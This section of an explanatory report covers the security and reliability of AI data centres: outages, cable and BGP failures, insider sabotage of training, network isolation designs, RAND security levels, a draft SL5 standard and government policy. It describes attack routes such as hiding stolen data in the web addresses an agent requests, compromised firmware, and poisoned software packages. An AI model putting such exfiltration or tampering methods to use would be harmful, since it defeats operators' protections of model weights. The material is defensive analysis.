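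| Date | Cause | Duration | AI services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | A routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's GPU servers from the network | More than 10 hours | ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer service |
| 20 October 2025 | A software fault at Amazon's cloud removed the address of an important database | About 15 hours | Perplexity and others |
| 18 November 2025 | A faulty file crashed Cloudflare's traffic software | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in total | ChatGPT, Claude and others |

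Cloudflare forwards traffic between users and websites and filters out attacks. In November 2025, its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused duplicate entries in a file used to detect automated visitors. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the traffic-forwarding software, which crashed. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude could still run, but many users couldn't reach them.

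Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a very large attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to fail at the same time. This is a good reason to be cautious about early explanations of an outage. A small AI company probably can't absorb a large flood of traffic without help from a company like Cloudflare, but relying on one means that an outage there can also take down the AI company's service. A second route to the service would help, provided the two routes don't both depend on the same company at some other point.

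### Cut cables and routing errors

Damage to a long-distance cable usually slows a service instead of stopping it, because traffic can take another route. When several cables in the Red Sea broke in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic and warned customers of longer delays. An industry group thought commercial shipping was probably responsible.

A training run spread over several sites is more vulnerable, since it sends far more data and its machines may have to wait for each other. In the earlier two-site example, each exchange takes 6.8 seconds, but it would take 13.6 seconds if the operator had split the link's capacity evenly between two separate routes and someone cut one. If there were only one route and someone cut it, synchronous training would stop until engineers repaired it. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo, in which sites don't wait for one another, should let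 the remaining sites continue.

Deliberate damage to a cable can be hard to prove. Finnish prosecutors charged three officers of the tanker Eagle S after several undersea cables broke in December 2024, but a Helsinki court dismissed the case in October 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction.

Traffic can also fail to arrive when every cable is intact. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and a wrong announcement can send traffic to the wrong place or nowhere. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. Its servers then withdrew the announcements that let outsiders find them, and Facebook was unreachable for about six hours. The failure also disabled many of the tools that engineers needed to repair it. An AI data centre can avoid losing its repair tools in this way if its management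 network still works when the main one fails.

An attacker can redirect users' traffic by making false BGP announcements. TLS should stop the attacker from reading the redirected conversations, but users would still lose the service. Many networks now block the simplest false announcements by checking signed records of who may announce which addresses.

### Has anyone deliberately disrupted a training run?

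At least one documented case involved an insider. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial products or large language models, and called reports of damage to a job on more than 8,000 GPUs seriously exaggerated. According to press reports, the intern tampered with software, so this wasn't an attack on the network itself.

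No public report appears to describe an outsider stopping a large language-model training run through the network. The criminals who took over Ray clusters may have slowed the cluster owners' work, but they wanted the computing power and tried to avoid notice.

The lack of known cases of sabotage is not very reassuring, because careful sabotage could look like an ordinary failure. Diagnostic tools can identify which server failed but not whether someone caused the failure. Meta's Llama 3 run had nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day, so engineers could easily have mistaken an additional one caused by sabotage for a hardware fault.

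## How far can an AI system be cut off from networks and still be useful?

An operator can stop many attackers by removing the connections they use. But researchers, customers and AI agents use the same connections, so each step towards isolation makes some useful work slower or impossible.

### From an open cloud to an air gap

The least isolated arrangement is a rented cluster whose servers can connect freely to the internet. Researchers log in from anywhere, servers download software when they need it, and agents browse the web. An intruder on one of those servers can also send data anywhere.

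An operator can divide the cluster into zones, with firewalls that allow only certain kinds of traffic between them. An intruder on a gateway server then can't connect directly to the storage system, but machines within a zone may still trust one another.

A zero-trust network checks who sent each request and whether the sender has permission, even if the request comes from inside the network. This works well for logins, file requests and job schedulers. It is harder to apply to training traffic, because a replica can send tens of millions of packets per update, and no central program could approve them one by one. The operator would instead have to check each machine when it connects and let the network cards authenticate the packets. Zero trust also does little against an intruder on a server authorized to hold the weights, because that server's requests pass the checks.

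A stricter operator closes every outside connection except a few monitored gateways. Servers install software from an internal copy that staff have checked, and agents reach the web through a filter. With so few exits, the operator can also cap outbound data. Agents that use the web remain a problem, since a thief can hide stolen data in the address of a page the agent requests.

A one-way link, or data diode, has a light transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can reverse the flow. It can deliver updates and training text to a cluster that can't send anything back. Because the cluster can't confirm that the data arrived, the sender has to repeat it or add extra data for repairing errors. Serving customers requires traffic in both directions, and a second link for the replies can also carry stolen data out.

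A cluster with an air gap has no connection to outside networks at all, and people carry data in and out on disks.

| Design | Attackers it stops or hinders | Attackers who remain | Work it makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cloud | None | All | None |
| Separate zones | Intruders in another zone | Intruders in the same zone, administrators | Moving data between research and public services |
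| Zero trust | Anyone on the network without a valid identity | Intruders on an authorised machine, insiders | Quick experiments, use of older software |
| A few monitored gateways | Outsiders looking for open ports, thieves sending data straight out | Customers, anyone who takes over a gateway | Installing software, agents' use of the web |
| Inward one-way link | Thieves who need a network route out | Insiders, saboteurs who tamper with updates | Serving customers, live web use, remote repairs |
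| Air gap | Anyone who needs an outside connection | Insiders, saboteurs who tamper with disks or equipment, spies near the building | All of the above, plus routine updates |

Attackers have crossed air gaps. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection, and probably got in on a USB drive. RAND reports that Stuxnet used at least four zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Isolation can also delay repairs for known flaws, which leaves servers vulnerable to insiders even when the air gap keeps outsiders from reaching them.

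### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report and defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main demands on networks and access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic protections such as multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights on a limited number of monitored systems |
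| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Dedicated devices for the weights, an advanced form of zero trust |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage for the weights, output limits built into hardware, the strictest grade of zero trust |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, with very few permitted transfers |

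The jump from SL3 to SL4 is largely due to the number of zero-days an attacker has. RAND argues that software monitoring and a modest number of defences can work against an attacker with two zero-days but not against one with 50. The most important protections at SL4 must therefore be in hardware.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, they would get through both layers at SL3 25% of the time, all four at SL4 6% of the time and all eight at SL5 0.4% of the time. Real layers are rarely that independent, because one administrator's password may open several of them.

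RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. SL5 allows a company to take weights out of isolated storage to serve users, but RAND said doing this securely needed more research.

The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about limits on output, which some considered very useful and easy to tolerate, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work.

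### A draft standard for the highest level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical members include security engineers from frontier developers. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

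The draft describes two areas, one inside the other. The outer one is a network with no connection to the outside world, where researchers work and AI models run experiments. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training and running the models. Hardware restricts how much data can leave an enclave. This limit is meant to work even if nobody notices a theft, but it only works if the weights are much larger than the output researchers need.

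Researchers have to test and sign all code before it can run in an enclave. To stay under the cap on outgoing data, they can summarise results inside the enclave and send out only the summary, or remove a model's reasoning from its answers. Staff screen all outside data for hidden attacks before it enters, although Thiergart and colleagues say no existing method reliably detects attacks by sophisticated opponents.

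The isolated network can't serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they are considering a company whose AI has nearly automated AI research. They expect such a company to earn a growing share of its money by using its best models internally. It could still sell access to weaker models from an ordinary data centre.

The draft also makes training across several sites much harder. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network may join two enclaves directly, so transfers above the cap travel on encrypted disks. A courier who drives 100 terabytes for ten hours moves data at an average of 22 gigabits a second, so the problem is the delay rather than the amount of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients once a day. If each step takes ten seconds, the sites would run 8,640 steps between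 exchanges, about 17 times the longest interval in the earlier test of infrequent synchronisation, where quality had already fallen slightly.

The outer network can include offices and data centres in different cities, so its air gap partly depends on encryption. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this setup can protect a long-distance link from attack by a state.

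Current chips don't meet the draft's requirements either. Under the draft, accelerators must protect their own memory even when the server's processor is compromised, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on the processor for this. Vendors of commercial confidential computing also don't claim that it withstands physical attacks. New chip features take years to develop, so a company can't add them at short notice.

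Work on the lower levels also continues. NIST (2026) held a July workshop whose agenda included a RAND standard for SL3 as well as the SL5 draft.

### What developers say they have reached

No frontier developer appears to have claimed publicly that it has reached SL4 or SL5. In its July 2026 report on protecting research ideas, RAND said that most frontier developers might already be taking measures like those at its lower levels.

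Anthropic (2026) describes an attempt at isolation in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype and run some of its usual work on it to measure the loss of productivity, but it did not say how large the loss was. The prototype lacked matching physical security because the company had put other work first.

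Anthropic has started using some of the prototype's controls in its normal systems and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also now signs all the tokens its models send over its internal network so that it can detect tampering. So far, signature checks have found one harmless fault.

Anthropic no longer promises to reach a particular RAND level by itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry once AI can, for example, fully replace a developer's research staff, but Anthropic says it can't commit to this unless its competitors do the same. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. It now argues that pausing alone could leave the least careful companies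 in the lead.

Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly do the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, the models that the SL5 draft is meant to protect could exist at least a year before the task force expects anyone to be able to meet the draft's requirements.

### What NIST recommends

Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft for NIST is more general. It doesn't define levels or match each measure to a type of attacker. Much of their advice concerns the AI gateway, where they want operators to screen prompts and log requests and answers to detect distillation and other misuse. They also recommend monitoring which users and programs access data and models, and how programs communicate inside the data centre.

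Operators can combine zero trust with hardware that they can trust more than ordinary software. A root of trust, a small component that outsiders can't alter, checks each piece of software before a server starts it. Confidential computing then protects data during processing. Guo and Tomlinson say that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model even if one component is compromised. That claim is too optimistic if the compromised component is a server that already holds the full weights.

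The other recommendations are mostly about reliability and management. A person should approve important actions, such as releasing a new model to the public. Training software should recover from faults without restarting the whole run. Operators should build security and automatic checks into a data centre from the start.

The NIST draft mentions air gaps and limits on gateway traffic as options for some sites but gives no numbers or designs. It leaves the building, power, cooling, staff and supply chain to separate work, though it does describe supply-chain threats. Guo and Tomlinson took comments until 25 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

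### When the equipment itself is compromised

An air gap doesn't help if the attacker's code is already in the equipment. Accelerators, network cards, switches and the optical modules that turn electrical signals into light all contain firmware that a supplier, or a spy with access to a shipment, could alter before delivery. Guo and Tomlinson warn that demand for AI hardware has shortened development cycles and left the supply chain concentrated and poorly secured.

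End-to-end encryption stops a compromised optical module or switch from reading the traffic. A compromised network card is worse because it handles the data before encryption and may be able to read the server's memory.

An air gap makes spying through compromised equipment harder, because the malicious code has no direct way to send data out or receive commands. It doesn't prevent sabotage, since the code could be set to corrupt gradients or shut down links on a certain date.

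Checking firmware at startup detects changes made after the manufacturer approved it. But if the manufacturer's version contains a backdoor, the check accepts it. Buying from two suppliers helps when data passes through one supplier's device and then the other's, as it does with the encryption devices in the SL5 draft. It helps less with network cards, because one compromised card can expose its server's data even if other servers use the other supplier's cards. At SL5, RAND allows only hardware that a company makes itself or buys from an extremely reliable source. That would be very hard to achieve for every part of a large cluster.

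In October 2026 NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium demonstrated this kind of risk. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) says they showed how a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells products that protect firmware, hardware and AI infrastructure, so it benefits if customers worry about such attacks. NVIDIA's involvement makes the result more credible, but a demonstration can't show how often real attackers do this.

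Software can also carry an attack into an isolated network. Guo and Tomlinson cite a malicious package called torchtriton, which attackers inserted into the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used AI programming framework, in December 2022. An isolated cluster could install such a package with its regular updates. The air gap would stop the package from sending stolen data directly to the internet, but would not stop it from damaging files inside the cluster.

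### Can existing data centres be made secure enough?

Gladstone AI, a US consultancy, argued in an April 2025 report that operators can't retrofit existing sites to withstand attacks by states. Thiergart and colleagues make the weaker claim that some parts of SL5 take too long to add at short notice. An operator can install gateways, identity checks and new network cards in a working data centre. It is much harder to shield a finished building against spies who pick up electromagnetic signals from outside, or to replace every chip and switch whose origin is in doubt.

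SecurityWeek, reporting on an analysis by Lava Labs, concluded that companies can't model new AI data centres on existing ones. It said the GPU shortage often leads new sites to use less suitable processors with weaker isolation.

Others think ordinary cloud security stops most real attacks if it is properly applied, and the known cases support them. For example, a correctly configured firewall would have stopped the attacks on Ray clusters. RAND cites a Google Cloud finding that weak passwords account for nearly half of security incidents on customers' accounts, and says state hackers exploit them too. Spending a company's budget on shielded rooms while leaving a default password on its gateway would be a poor choice.

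But the known attackers were mostly criminals, so these cases are weak evidence of what a state could do if it were willing to spend years and a billion dollars on one target. Such a state could use zero-days, and installing updates promptly doesn't help against a flaw that nobody else knows about. RAND cites an earlier study in which the median time before someone else found the same flaw was five years.

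Ordinary measures are therefore the better first investment for almost any company, and isolation matters mainly for the few models that a state would make a top-priority target. RAND similarly advises companies to get one security level working well before paying for the next, but to start early on measures that take years if they expect to need them.

Air gaps don't guarantee safety from state hackers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that foreign hackers frequently break into even high-security government systems.

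### What governments could do, and what they have required

IAPS argues that private companies will spend too little on security because they don't pay the full cost of a breach, which may also harm national security and other companies. After consulting 21 experts, it made four proposals:

1. Develop a security standard for AI data centres, starting with current good practice and adding stricter levels later.
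2. Pay for research into neglected problems, such as chips that leak secrets through their power use or electromagnetic signals.
3. Have AI companies and governments share information about attacks and near misses. OpenAI, for example, did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it thought the attacker had no connection to a foreign government.
4. Find out which important components come from China and move their production to more trusted places.

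For the United States, IAPS suggested that NIST write the standard and that the Commerce Department discourage Chinese components through trade rules. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, calls for a national effort to reach RAND's highest security level.

The first proposal has made some progress. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and the NIST draft is a response, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). However, private companies don't have to follow NIST's guidance.

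California's SB 53 law goes slightly further by requiring large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on. The voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply includes a similar commitment for the model's whole life, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). In June 2026 the European standards body ETSI published more specific requirements for AI computing platforms. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that they include checks on software at startup and a ban on remote access to accounts with full control of a system.

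No government appears to require private AI developers in general to put their models behind an air gap.
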